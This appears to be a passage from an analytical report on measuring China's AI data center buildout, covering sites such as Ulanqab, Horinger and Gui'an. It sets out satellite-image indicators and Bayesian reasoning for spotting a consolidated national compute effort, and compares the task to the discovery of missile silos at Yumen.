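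The regional record should therefore leave out Z.AI, which the analyst can list separately with other sites that have no known location. Adding it to Inner Mongolia on a guess would raise the region's total by a gigawatt. The part already running may be small. 凤凰网科技 says Z.AI has begun partial operation and has built or runs several clusters of more than 10,000 chips, possibly at other sites. If the chips are Ascend 910Cs, 10,000 of them would need only about 16 MW.

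### Gui'an and Zhongwei

Huawei's largest data center is in Gui'an, Guizhou. The Next Web cites an AFP reporter who visited in July 2026 and found a cluster of European-style buildings, with a clock tower and an arched bridge, giving off a constant low hum. Dozens more data centers have gone up in the province in recent years.

The hum is reasonable evidence that Huawei's campus is running, but it doesn't help estimate the site's capacity in megawatts. Filings are more useful for the newer AZ3 and Southern Energy sites, but an analyst needs recent images of both to be sure which column each belongs in.

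Provincial debt could slow construction in Gui'an. In 2024 Guizhou ranked 30th among China's provinces for debt relative to revenue, and The Next Web attributes much of that debt to construction. If several months of clear images show no change at a site, it should therefore stay listed as under construction, with a note of when work seems to have stopped.

Zhongwei, in Ningxia, has developed more slowly and was still one of the smaller clusters in about 2024, according to Sinocities. The largest recent announcement is a 1 GW "green data center" by Jinko Power, which appears in Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*. This consultancy list supports an entry in the first column only.

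Jinko Power's main business is solar power, so it is worth checking whether the gigawatt refers to the data center or to the power stations that supply it. The difference can be large. In Ulanqab, Centrin Data has built 300 MW of wind and solar capacity for its data center and expects to use 848 million kilowatt-hours a year from it, an average of 97 MW.

### The record in December 2026

The table combines these entries with those from earlier sections. Megawatts refer to IT power unless the source doesn't specify, as with the gigawatt plans. A dash means the record has no reliable entry, not that the value is zero.

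| Place | Announced | Under construction | Structurally complete | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab, whole city | 109 projects signed, including those in later columns | 22 projects | About 650 MW (260,000 racks) | About 1,150 MW (460,000 racks) |
| VNET, Ulanqab | – | About 479 MW | – | 221 MW |
| Envision, Ulanqab | 2 GW planned | – | 120,000 m² building | Some, amount unknown |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | About 1 GW, at least 160,000 chips | Unconfirmed | – | – |
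| Huawei, Horinger | Possible second phase | About 135 MW | 46 MW | 170 MW |
| Gui'an, Guizhou | Huawei AZ3, 136–238 MW | Southern Energy, four halls planned | – | Huawei, Apple and Tencent sites |
| Zhongwei, Ningxia | Jinko Power, 1 GW | – | – | Amazon and carrier sites |
| Qinghai | Turing Town, 20,000 petaflops | – | – | – |
| Xinjiang, three sites | About 85,000 petaflops | 16,000 petaflops | 14,500 petaflops | 40,000 petaflops |

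The Ulanqab total already includes VNET's campus and probably Envision's, so adding the rows together would count some capacity twice. VNET's 479 MW excludes buildings 10 and 11, which had foundations under way in March 2026 but have no power estimate.

The Xinjiang row covers Karamay, Tuoli and Yiwu, mostly as of the start of 2026. Its figures for planned capacity exclude capacity already operating, so that nothing is counted twice. The second column includes Tuoli's January 2026 groundbreaking, and the third includes the equipment that Yiwu was still connecting.

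Gui'an and Zhongwei look small mainly because the record has few figures for them. An analyst could start to fill the gaps with one sharp summer image of each cluster's main park.

### Converting 363,000 petaflops

Officials put Inner Mongolia's computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, nearly four times as much as two years earlier. Xinhua doesn't give the numerical precision, so the total would equal the output of about 183,000 H100s if measured at 8-bit precision or 367,000 at 16-bit.

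Estimates based on satellite images can help decide between the readings. Epoch AI's estimates for VNET's Ulanqab campus and Huawei's Horinger campus alone add up to 204,000 H100e, more than the entire region would have under the 8-bit reading. The Next Web also gives official August totals for Ulanqab and for Horinger New Area, so each place can be compared separately.

| Place | Official petaflops | H100s if 8-bit | H100s if 16-bit | Image-based estimate |
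|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 363,000 | 183,000 | 367,000 | 204,000 (both campuses) |
| Ulanqab | 172,000 | 87,000 | 174,000 | 123,000 (VNET) |
| Horinger New Area | 150,000 | 76,000 | 152,000 | 81,000 (Huawei) |

In every row, the campuses exceed the 8-bit total but fit within the 16-bit one. Ulanqab is the best test because even if Epoch AI's estimate for VNET is too high by its usual factor of 1.4, the campus would have about 88,000 H100e, leaving nothing for the rest of the city under the 8-bit reading. The Horinger row is weaker evidence because Huawei's building 5 opened only in August. If officials hadn't counted it yet, the campus capacity to compare with their total would be about 41,000 H100e, and either format could be right.

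Another campus in the Hohhot area also makes the 16-bit reading more likely there. China Mobile's intelligent computing center in Hohhot paid about 290 million yuan for electricity in 2025, according to a city press release cited by The Next Web. At the local price of 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that is around 800 million kilowatt-hours, or an average of 92 MW. With a PUE of 1.2, the equipment would draw 77 MW, enough for roughly 37,000 to 53,000 H100e if nearly all of it were AI servers. Only the 16-bit reading is high enough to include both this capacity and Huawei's 81,000 H100e.

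Ulanqab's 172,000 petaflops cannot refer to ordinary 32-bit operations. That would take about 2.6 million H100s and 3,700 MW of IT power, but the city's data services drew an average of 920 MW in the first half of the year.

A national comparison also favors reading the official petaflop figures as 16-bit. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) reported in May that Inner Mongolia had 277,000 petaflops, roughly 17% of the country's AI computing. That implies a national total of about 1.6 million petaflops, equivalent to 1.6 million H100s if measured in 16-bit or 800,000 if measured in 8-bit. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had around 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Official figures could well omit smuggled chips, so they should be somewhat lower than Epoch AI's.

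Under the 16-bit reading, VNET would have about 71% of Ulanqab's computing capacity, even though Caixin Global reports that Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the city's data centers. Epoch AI may have overestimated VNET's capacity, or VNET's halls may not have been full. Or Alibaba may use many chips like Nvidia's H20, which draw a lot of power but add few petaflops, in which case the official total would be a poor measure of how much hardware Alibaba has there.

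### Why announcements run ahead of buildings

In May 2026, Inner Mongolia's planned investment in computing totaled 731.1 billion yuan, of which projects already in operation made up 7.46%. Trivium China concludes that the region plans to expand its computing infrastructure more than tenfold.

That may be too simple, because 7.46% of the plan is about 55 billion yuan, and Epoch AI estimates that VNET's operating buildings alone cost $8.4 billion, or about 57 billion yuan. One campus can't account for all the operating investment in the region. The official figure may exclude tenants' chips, or projects with unfinished phases. Epoch AI may also have overestimated the cost. The 7% is a share of planned spending, and the share of capacity already running could be much higher.

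A gap remains, partly because of what the announcements include. A signing usually covers every phase of a project, including phases that may be years away. The totals can also include things that aren't data centers. In August, Inner Mongolia signed 12 projects worth 186.46 billion yuan, and The Next Web reports that they include factories for computing and electrical equipment. Dividing such a total by the cost of a megawatt would overstate the planned data center capacity.

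Chips are another reason, because they account for much of the cost of an AI data center and operators install them last. Сизов (2026), in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, reports that Huawei can make only hundreds of thousands of 950DT chips this year, and that DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill. But construction in China normally takes 6 to 12 months, according to Caixin Global, which says a modular AI data center in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days. A company that orders its chips and its building on the same day may well have an empty hall until the chips arrive.

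Power connections can cause a similar delay. The Star reports that in some parts of China the grid takes longer to build than the data center. In satellite images, a hall without electricity may look the same as one without chips, unless the substation is outdoors and visibly unfinished.

Local governments also have reasons to announce more capacity than they can fill. Hub status brings investment, and officials face few consequences if the later phases of a large signed project are never built. The central government has repeatedly warned against wasteful building, and large projects now need national approval before construction starts. Analysts can record whether a project has this approval, since a project without it is less likely to move beyond the announcement stage soon.

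After a year or two, the record will show how much to discount new announcements. In Tuoli, one-sixth of the capacity on file was running by early 2026. In Ulanqab, about 64% of the racks already built are in use, but this ratio isn't comparable to Tuoli's because it leaves out capacity that exists only on paper. Applying it to DeepSeek's gigawatt would assume that the building already exists.

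## Owners, tenants and the pace of commercial construction

Whether a campus in Ulanqab is part of a national AI effort depends mostly on who uses its chips, which outsiders often learn last. One company may hold the land, another may own the building, and a third may own the chips and rent them to a fourth. A record that lists VNET only as "the owner" could lead a reader to mistake a landlord for an AI developer.

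### Four questions about one site

| Question | Documents most likely to answer it | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the land? | Land-use notices, environmental filings | The name is often an unfamiliar project company |
| Who owns the building? | Completion acceptance notices, company accounts | The owner may rent out every hall |
| Who owns the chips? | Server tenders, contract awards | Private companies needn't publish tenders |
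| Who uses the chips? | Lease announcements, tenants' statements, job advertisements | Landlords often withhold the customer's name |

The landholder is usually the least informative of the four. The state owns all urban land in China and grants companies the right to use it for a fixed period, so a city government's name on a land document is normal. The company receiving the land is often a local subsidiary whose parent can be identified in the national company register.

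After construction, the developer files a completion acceptance notice with the local authorities, like the one for building 2 at Huawei's Horinger campus. The notice is good evidence of who commissioned the building but doesn't identify the tenants. A landlord's ownership can also change while its tenants stay. For example, Bamboo Works reports that investors linked to the battery maker CATL agreed to buy about 38% of the data center operator VNET for nearly $1 billion.

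In a wholesale lease, the landlord typically provides space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the servers. In September 2025 VNET announced a 40 MW order for a campus near Beijing. According to *VNET secures 40MW data center order from leading internet company* (2025), the unnamed customer would deploy domestic chips there. The tenant therefore seems to choose the chips and probably owns them.

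The chips' owner and user are often different companies too. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they use. At New Carlisle, for example, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. A site can also have several users, and Epoch AI sometimes can't tell what share each one has because rental terms for individual data centers are often secret.

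### Grading confidence

Epoch AI records the chip owner and the user separately and marks each as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". In a version of its database with 96 sites, it names an owner for 86 and a user for 71.

The grades for owner and user can differ at the same site. Globaia's copy of the data lists Alibaba as owner of the chips at Zhangbei with the grade "confident", but as their user with only "likely". That seems reasonable, because Alibaba also rents out computing power, so some of the chips could be running a customer's models.

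For Chinese sites, a workable rule is to grade an answer "confident" only when a first-hand document names both the company and the campus. "Likely" requires a credible press report that names the campus, or two independent clues that are hard to explain otherwise. An answer is "speculative" if the company merely fits what is known about the site. Ten articles that repeat one anonymous source count as one source. Each of the four answers needs its own grade, because an analyst can be certain who owns the building without knowing anything about the chips.

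### ByteDance in Ulanqab

VNET is clearly the landlord of the Ulanqab campus, because it announced the project itself at a signing ceremony with the city government. The owner and user of the chips are less certain. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, which owns TikTok, as both, but marks both entries "speculative".

The owner entry has already changed once. A table that Epoch AI published in September 2026 named VNET as the owner and ByteDance as the user. Listing ByteDance as the owner makes more sense if it brings its own servers, as VNET's customer near Beijing apparently does. The September table also left out the confidence grades, so anyone who copied it would have recorded a guess about the tenant as a fact.

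The best public evidence on ByteDance is a Bloomberg report, Cao and Cai's *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance* (2026), which cites unnamed people who said that ByteDance had ordered about 500 MW from VNET. VNET's order figures support that size. Quartr's *VNET Group (VNET) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) lists 862 MW of wholesale orders for the year to date, including about 345 MW from the second quarter. The remaining 517 MW or so most likely came in the first quarter, when Bloomberg published its report.

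None of this shows that the order is for Ulanqab. VNET has more than 50 data centers in over 30 cities, and its customers also include Alibaba and Tencent. The four operating buildings were probably finished before the order, so the order is weak evidence of who occupies them. It fits the unfinished buildings better, since Epoch AI expects them to add 479 MW, but the similarity in size could easily be a coincidence. "Speculative" is the right grade until a document or named source connects ByteDance to the campus.

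### The national total

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, contains the most detailed count of China's data centers. It puts the total at over 24 GW in more than 1,000 facilities. Projects with delivery dates would add about 20 GW, and other announced projects about 30 GW. It forecasts that the United States will have 56 GW at the end of 2026. These totals include ordinary data centers as well as those built for AI.

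ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity, or nearly 5 GW, and rents almost all of it. The state-owned carriers own about a third, or 8 GW. The two shares may overlap, because ByteDance can rent from a carrier.

Lease announcements cover only part of this market. VNET and GDS, the two Chinese landlords listed in the United States, signed 1.3 GW of wholesale orders in the first half of 2026. But they have won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders since 2024, and many other landlords publish much less.

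SemiAnalysis's article previews a database the company sells and argues that others have measured the market badly, so it is partly an advertisement. Outsiders can't check the building-by-building records without paying, but they can compare the total with official rack counts. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) reports that China had more than 14.45 million standard racks in use in March 2026. At 2.5 kilowatts each, those racks would amount to 36 GW, about 1.5 times the SemiAnalysis total.

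Some of that gap probably comes from small operators that SemiAnalysis doesn't track, and some from racks with less power than their nominal rating. Published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to SemiAnalysis, so a factor of 1.5 is fairly good agreement.

Official figures for AI computing have grown much faster than a count of buildings would suggest. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives a national total of 788,000 petaflops for June 2025 and specifies the 16-bit format, which also fits Inner Mongolia's figures best. A year later the total was 2.45 million petaflops, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, China added the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in twelve months. Part of the increase may come from a broader count, since the research firm IDC had not expected China to reach 2.78 million petaflops until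 2028.

### How fast ordinary builders work

Chinese companies routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in under 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues. A single facility built at that pace averages at least 8 MW a month, so VNET's average of 11 MW a month across four buildings in Ulanqab is unremarkable. Ten landlords that each started a 100 MW facility in the same spring could add a gigawatt within a year without central direction.

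These delivery times aren't directly comparable with the time from land clearing to operation, because they may start later, at groundbreaking, and end earlier, when the tenant can move in.

Factory-built modules account for some of the speed. Tencent was already using its third generation of modular data centers in 2014. Electricity supply also affects the pace. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China added more than three times France's installed generating capacity in 2025. In advanced economies, by contrast, building a transmission line can take four to eight years.

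China aims to add another 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030. The 50 GW of planned data centers in the SemiAnalysis count would equal about 3% of that, although much of the new capacity will be wind and solar, which on average produce well below their maximum. SemiAnalysis describes Chinese builders as largely free of power constraints. That may be true nationally, but The Star's report of data centers waiting for the grid suggests it isn't true everywhere.

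### Empty racks during a shortage

According to AIwire (2025), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. A broader version, that 80% of China's data centers are idle, is now widely repeated. By mid-2026 a JPMorgan report had applied the figure to data centers in general. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) objects that this lumps AI centers together with ordinary hosting and cloud facilities.

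A state research institute estimates that China's AI centers could supply about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. One chip running all year provides 8,760 hours, so the supply equals about 434,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone sold 800,000 Ascend chips that year. The institute's figure therefore probably leaves out much of the computing that large companies run for themselves, which is likely to be used more heavily.

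Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud gets another common figure, 30%, by multiplying two averages. The chips are about 50% loaded, and they work at about 60% of their potential efficiency. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the chips are switched off, and many of them could be drawing a lot of power while producing little useful work.

The shortage of AI chips is just as well documented. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, says that almost no chips in the company's cloud servers are idle. Huxiu estimates that Chinese factories can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million.

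Thousands of racks can sit empty while companies are short of AI capacity, because computing capacity isn't interchangeable. Everlyn and colleagues trace much of the vacancy to the industry's history of renting small amounts of space to many customers, whereas AI developers want large blocks of dense capacity. An older hall that supplies a few kilowatts per rack can't take an AI rack that needs more than 100 kilowatts unless the owner replaces much of its power and cooling equipment.

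Some AI centers have the wrong chips or the wrong location. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, points out that training models requires large clusters, while running finished models takes smaller ones. Zheng adds that places with cheap power often lack customers. Poor engineering makes this worse. Guancha argues that a badly networked cluster of 1,000 chips may do less work than a well-tuned cluster of 200.

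Some vacancy is also normal in a growing business. VNET had 1,007 MW of wholesale capacity in service at the end of June 2026, and about a quarter of it was unused despite record orders. Its mature data centers were nearly full, so most of the empty space was probably in new halls that customers were still filling.

### What an empty hall looks like from above

An empty hall is easiest to recognize when the shell is finished but has no cooling equipment, perhaps with bare concrete pads where the chillers will go. A hall with all its cooling but few servers is harder to recognize, since still fans and an empty parking lot are weak evidence. In one entry for OpenAI's Abilene site, Epoch AI judged that two buildings that looked complete were still ramping up, partly because fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two.

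A hall full of underused chips is the hardest to detect. Idle servers still draw power and give off heat, so the fans run and the cooling plant appears warm in a thermal image. Guancha distinguishes five measures of use: filled racks, running servers, chip load, training efficiency and paid orders. Satellite images can offer clues to the first two at best.

The resulting error can be very large. Huxiu describes a park in western China where a new hall for 100,000 domestic chips has less than 20% of its racks filled. If the hall were designed for Ascend 910Cs, it would need about 137 MW of IT power at the ratio Epoch AI uses for VNET's Ulanqab campus, or 157 MW at its ratio for Horinger. An analyst who counted a complete cooling plant would estimate 76,000 H100e, but the true figure would be below about 15,000. If the operator had installed only enough cooling for the first racks, counting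 the chillers would give roughly the right figure. Empty chiller pads are therefore worth recording as well as chillers.

A project's budget can also be a sign that its hall may stand empty. In July 2026 work began on an AI center in Qingyang, in Gansu, with a total investment of 5.1 billion yuan and a first phase designed for 100,000 chips. That is 51,000 yuan per chip, including the building, or about a sixth of what the project in Hubei planned to pay for each H200. Chinese chips may be cheaper, but tenants will probably still have to buy most of them. If tenants are slow to arrive, the hall could be structurally complete long before it holds many servers.

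### Why building continues, and what officials have said

Local governments have reasons to build even when existing halls are half empty. Huxiu explains that the governments' performance targets cover investment, racks and petaflops, while companies care about the chip-hours they can sell and the cost of running a model. A new AI center meets those targets when it opens, even if no one rents it.

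TechSpot, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that developers announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024 and had completed at least 150 by the end of 2024. By June 2026, China had more than 500 AI centers in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that towns and counties are now winning investment that some major cities wanted, and that experts worry about overbuilding.

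The central government has sent mixed signals. In late 2025, Tao described its policy as building moderately ahead of demand, and local subsidies encouraged construction. In early 2026, Shi Ke, a member of China's national political advisory body, called for strict supervision to keep AI centers from becoming "digital unfinished buildings", a reference to abandoned housing projects. Huxiu also reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, has tightened the rules on where companies can build large new centers. The advisory body can't issue orders, so the planning agency's rules are the stronger sign of a change in policy, although Huxiu's account of them is second-hand.

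Some newer subsidies may do more to fill the halls. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for large facilities that use domestic chips. Because an empty hall uses little electricity, these discounts reward operating a data center more than building one.

### The worldwide record

The largest commercial sites elsewhere also provide a benchmark for Chinese campuses. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single AI data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. The record rose from 237 MW at Google's Papillion site in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026.

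Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, putting it back ahead of New Carlisle. From August 2024 to late November 2026, the record doubled about every eleven and a half months, which is still within the original interval.

The trend rests on only six record events, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. Epoch AI's coverage is also concentrated in the United States, so it could have missed a record-holder elsewhere. The trend describes only the size of the largest site, which can grow much faster or slower than a country's total capacity.

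By this standard, even VNET's planned expansion in Ulanqab is ordinary. The campus is projected to grow from 221 MW in December 2025 to 700 MW in September 2027, doubling every 12 or 13 months. New Carlisle had passed 700 MW by March 2026, about a year and a half before VNET's campus is due to reach that capacity.

Extending the ten-month trend to 2028 would probably set the commercial benchmark too high. Epoch AI expects three record-setting sites that year, but they would have only about half the power needed to match the trend. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,260 MW in May 2028. The projected size of actual sites is a better guide for comparisons that far ahead.

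## Scale and speed that would point to a national effort

If the Chinese government moved to one campus every Ascend 910C that Huawei had sold by March 2026, the campus would need about 1.4 GW of IT power, more than eight times what Huawei has in operation at Horinger. It would be obvious in a recent satellite image. But companies already plan campuses of that size for ordinary customers, so finding one wouldn't show that a national effort had begun.

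### The pooled stock

The calculation has three steps:

1. Cottier and Bye put sales at 907,000 chips. At 0.76 H100e each, they equal about 690,000 H100e.
2. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger uses 170 MW for 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kilowatts each.
3. Multiplying 690,000 by 2.1 kilowatts gives a little over 1.4 GW.

With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, total facility power would be 1.7 to 2.0 GW. Cooling the servers would take more than 1,200 air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. The sales figure is the least reliable input. If Bernstein's lower estimate for 2025 is right, Huawei had sold about 250,000 fewer chips, and the campus would need only 1.0 GW.

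The 910Cs also make up less than a third of China's AI computing capacity. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives a national total of 2,185 exaflops at the end of June, up 177% in a year. That growth rate is consistent with the 788 exaflops reported for June 2025, a 16-bit figure, which suggests the new total is also 16-bit and equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s. Pooling all of this capacity would take between 3 and 5 GW, depending on the chips.

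Gigawatt-scale data center projects are ordinary in China, even when a state-owned company builds them. Envision plans 2 GW in Ulanqab, and DeepSeek reportedly plans about 1 GW. State-owned China Mobile is building gigawatt-level parks, and its contracted AI data centers exceed 7 GW, according to China Daily.

### Five measures

No published source sets thresholds for recognizing a consolidated national effort in satellite images, so the ones below are provisional judgments. Where figures exist, the thresholds are slightly above the largest or fastest commercial example, and they should rise as commercial construction grows.

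| Measure | Provisional threshold | Innocent explanation | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of national chip stock | One site has 25% | A cloud company or landlord fills a very large campus | A 30 cm summer image of the cooling plant every year |
| Speed | 100 MW a month at one campus, for 12 months | A single large order from a tenant | Free images to date the roofs, two 30 cm images a year apart |
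| Matching halls | Five halls of one design, three unrelated owners, two provinces, starts within 90 days | A shared tenant or supplier | Sentinel-2 series, one 50 cm image per site |
| Spare power | Twice what all known buildings and filed phases need, for two years | Early grid construction, shared substations | 50 cm images of substations and power lines |
| Missing chips | Half of 20 halls idle a year after completion, while one site fills up | Overbuilding, a chip shortage, late grid connections | Winter images and night thermal images of all 20 |

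No western campus with a published power estimate passes any of the first three tests. The last two tests need data that nobody seems to have collected.

### One site's share of the chips

Share of the national stock is the measure closest to the definition of a consolidated national effort. Horinger has about 4% of the stock and VNET's Ulanqab campus about 6%. A single project's share can be even smaller. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a large model on 50,000 domestic chips. If those chips were all 910Cs, they would be under 2% of the stock.

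Commercial companies can concentrate chips much more than this. Tao cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%. If that ratio still holds, the United States has roughly 10 million H100e, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has about 11% of them. A 10% threshold would have flagged a private company's data center. At a 25% threshold, a site in China would need 550,000 H100e, or about 1.2 GW at Horinger's ratio.

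The measure covers only installed chips, because including planned ones would make it unreliable. Envision expects its Galaxy Campus to reach 1,000 exaflops, which is 46% of the national total in June 2026. But the campus would take years to fill, and the industry ministry wants the national total to reach 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030. Envision's share of that would be about 10%.

Measurement error is a bigger problem. Horinger's 90% confidence interval runs from 44% to 174% of the central estimate. If a site's interval had the same proportions, its central estimate would have to be about 1.24 million H100e, or 56% of the country's stock, for even the low end to pass the threshold of a quarter of the stock. A site with a central estimate below about 320,000 H100e, or 14%, would fall short even at the high end. Between those two figures, images alone aren't enough to determine whether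 a site passes the threshold. A contract or a tenant's statement that identified the chips would narrow the interval a lot.

A company can also come close to 25% without any single site doing so. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity, spread across buildings owned by many landlords. Although that figure covers all capacity and not just AI chips, it is a reason to apply the measure to sites rather than owners.

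### Megawatts per month

Building 1.4 GW in one year would require adding about 120 MW a month, roughly eleven times VNET's average in Ulanqab. The fastest commercial projection with usable figures is for Microsoft's Fairwater, which Epoch AI expects to grow from 369 MW in mid-2026 to about 2,260 MW in May 2028. That is 82 MW a month, so a threshold of 100 MW a month would be only slightly above the fastest projected commercial rate.

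The gap would be clearer inside China, where a campus that passed the threshold would account for a third of the planned national growth. Reaching the ministry's 2030 target from the June 2026 total would require adding about 141 exaflops a month nationwide. At Horinger's ratio, that would take 300 MW a month, or less if chips become more efficient.

The 12-month requirement excludes short bursts of construction, like the one at VNET's campus in late 2025. It is also better to count a building when it is structurally complete, because the date it starts operating depends on an assumed fit-out time.

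The cooling estimate is usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4, so a measured 100 MW a month could be anywhere from about 70 to 140. An analyst who wants to be fairly sure that the true rate is at least 100 MW a month should wait for a measured 140.

This measure can detect a crash program, but a slow pace is only weak evidence against a national effort. If a government spread the same 1.4 GW over two years, it would add 60 MW a month, which is slower than Fairwater and would not stand out.

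### Matching halls with different owners

Many data centers in China start construction at about the same time even without coordination. Nearly 400 AI centers were planned or under construction in June 2026. If their starts were spread evenly over two years, about 50 would fall in any 90-day period. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) counts 856 companies and other organizations with a stake in the buildout, so most of those 50 would have different owners.

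Simultaneous construction starts could point to a national effort if different companies' buildings also share a design. Builders began clearing all three zones at Horinger on the same day, for nearly identical buildings, but Huawei owns all three. Same-day starts on nearly identical buildings at several companies' sites in two provinces would be more unusual. To check for a shared design, an analyst could compare the length and width of the halls, the gaps between them and the layout of the generators. In an image with 50-centimeter resolution, the measurements of two halls built from the same drawings should agree to within a meter or two.

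The match could still have an ordinary explanation. A tenant like ByteDance might ask all its landlords for the same hall, or a supplier of factory-built modules could sell one design to everybody. Officials approve projects in batches, like the 39 in Xinjiang and Qinghai in late 2024, and builders in the north may all break ground in April after waiting out the winter. The analyst should therefore compare the starts with those of earlier springs and look for a common tenant before drawing any conclusion. If the three landlords share a customer, the match is not evidence of a national effort.

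### Spare power and missing chips

A campus for the pooled 910Cs would need eight or nine pairs of the largest common 220 kV transformers, or a connection at a higher voltage. Grid work can progress faster than work on the halls, so a power supply too large for the existing buildings might show how big the campus is meant to be.

Surplus substation capacity might also just reflect good planning. The substation for Fairwater's second building was ready at least 17 months before Epoch AI expects that building to operate, so the threshold requires the surplus to last two years. Everlyn and colleagues report that China's grid companies plan to spend over 5 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, so surplus capacity will be common. Because many Chinese substations are indoors, this measure depends on environmental filings at least as much as on images. A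 filing that lists a later phase usually explains the surplus.

Missing chips would be even harder to detect, because many racks are already idle. If the state took half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, the companies that had expected those chips would be left with nearly 1.2 GW of empty finished halls, at about 1.57 kilowatts per chip. Ulanqab alone already has around 650 MW of racks that aren't in operation.

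A chip shortage would also leave halls empty. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Empty halls are suspicious only if Huawei's chip output does not fall while they stay empty and one site keeps growing. The analyst therefore needs chip sales data as well as images of the 20 halls, and should choose the halls in advance to avoid favoring empty ones.

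### How far one observation should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that a particular large campus serves a consolidated national effort, and the campus then passes the speed threshold. The reader judges that a national campus would pass it half the time and a commercial campus of similar size 5% of the time. All these probabilities are illustrative.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 campuses like this one, 20 are national, and 10 of those pass. The other 980 are commercial, and 49 of those pass. Of the 59 that pass, 10 are national, so passing raises the probability that a campus is national from 2% to about 17%.

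Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

- odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The chance of the observation is 50% if the campus is national and 5% if it is commercial, so the likelihood ratio is 50% ÷ 5% = 10. The prior odds that the campus is national are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Multiplying these by 10 gives odds of 0.204, which is a probability of 17%.

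The table changes the assumptions, one row at a time.

| Case | Probability before | Likelihood ratio | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campus passes the speed threshold | 2% | 10 | 17% |
| Commercial campuses pass 20% of the time | 2% | 2.5 | 5% |
| The campus could be any of 50, and a national effort may not exist | 0.2% | 10 | 2% |
| The campus doesn't pass | 2% | 0.53 | 1% |
| It also passes a second, independent measure with a ratio of 3 | 2% | 30 | 38% |
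| No image, but a credible document with a ratio of 100 | 2% | 100 | 67% |

Analysts are most likely to get the third row wrong. If a reader gives a 10% chance that a national effort exists, and its main site is equally likely to be any of 50 campuses, each campus starts with a 0.2% chance of being that site. Even without a national effort, two or three of 50 commercial campuses would pass in an average year at a 5% pass rate. An analyst who searches all 50, finds the fastest and treats it as if it had been the only candidate will greatly overstate the evidence.

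What the second row describes will probably become more realistic as gigawatt campuses become more common, so the same observation will be weaker evidence of a national effort in 2028 than it is today.

The fifth row multiplies ratios, which is valid only if the observations have separate causes. One huge order from ByteDance could produce both fast building and matching halls, in which case the second observation would add almost nothing to the 17%.

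### The silo fields at Yumen and Hami

Outside analysts have recognized a Chinese state program from satellite images before. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) described about 120 silos for intercontinental missiles under construction near Yumen, in Gansu. Eveleth had found them in images that the company Planet took almost daily, at a resolution of only 3 meters. The field covers more than 1,000 square kilometers, while a single high-resolution image covered about 80, so Lewis and Eveleth thought that analysts could not have found it with high-resolution images alone.

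The first evidence was the sites' uniform design. Each had a distinctive shelter over it that analysts already knew from a missile training area at Jilantai, where parts of a silo had been visible outside. Some Yumen images also showed a circular excavation before the shelter went up. Each site was about 3 kilometers from its nearest neighbor, which supported the identification as silos. Trenches linked groups of ten to what may be launch control centers.

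The work was also fast. It began in March 2020, but builders did most of it after February 2021, only a few months before the discovery became public. (Lewis and Eveleth first said that all of it came after February, but corrected this when they found earlier work in old images.) A month after the discovery became public, the Federation of American Scientists announced a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* reports that the second field has about 110 silos in a similar grid and that construction there started in March 2021.

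According to Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base, analysts say*, the state-owned Global Times relayed suggestions that the silos might be foundations for wind turbines. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* mentions another site with a similar pattern but much shorter spacing, which did turn out to be for wind turbines. Sharper images were enough to distinguish the two. By then, builders had removed more than 40 shelters, exposing what looked like silo hatches.

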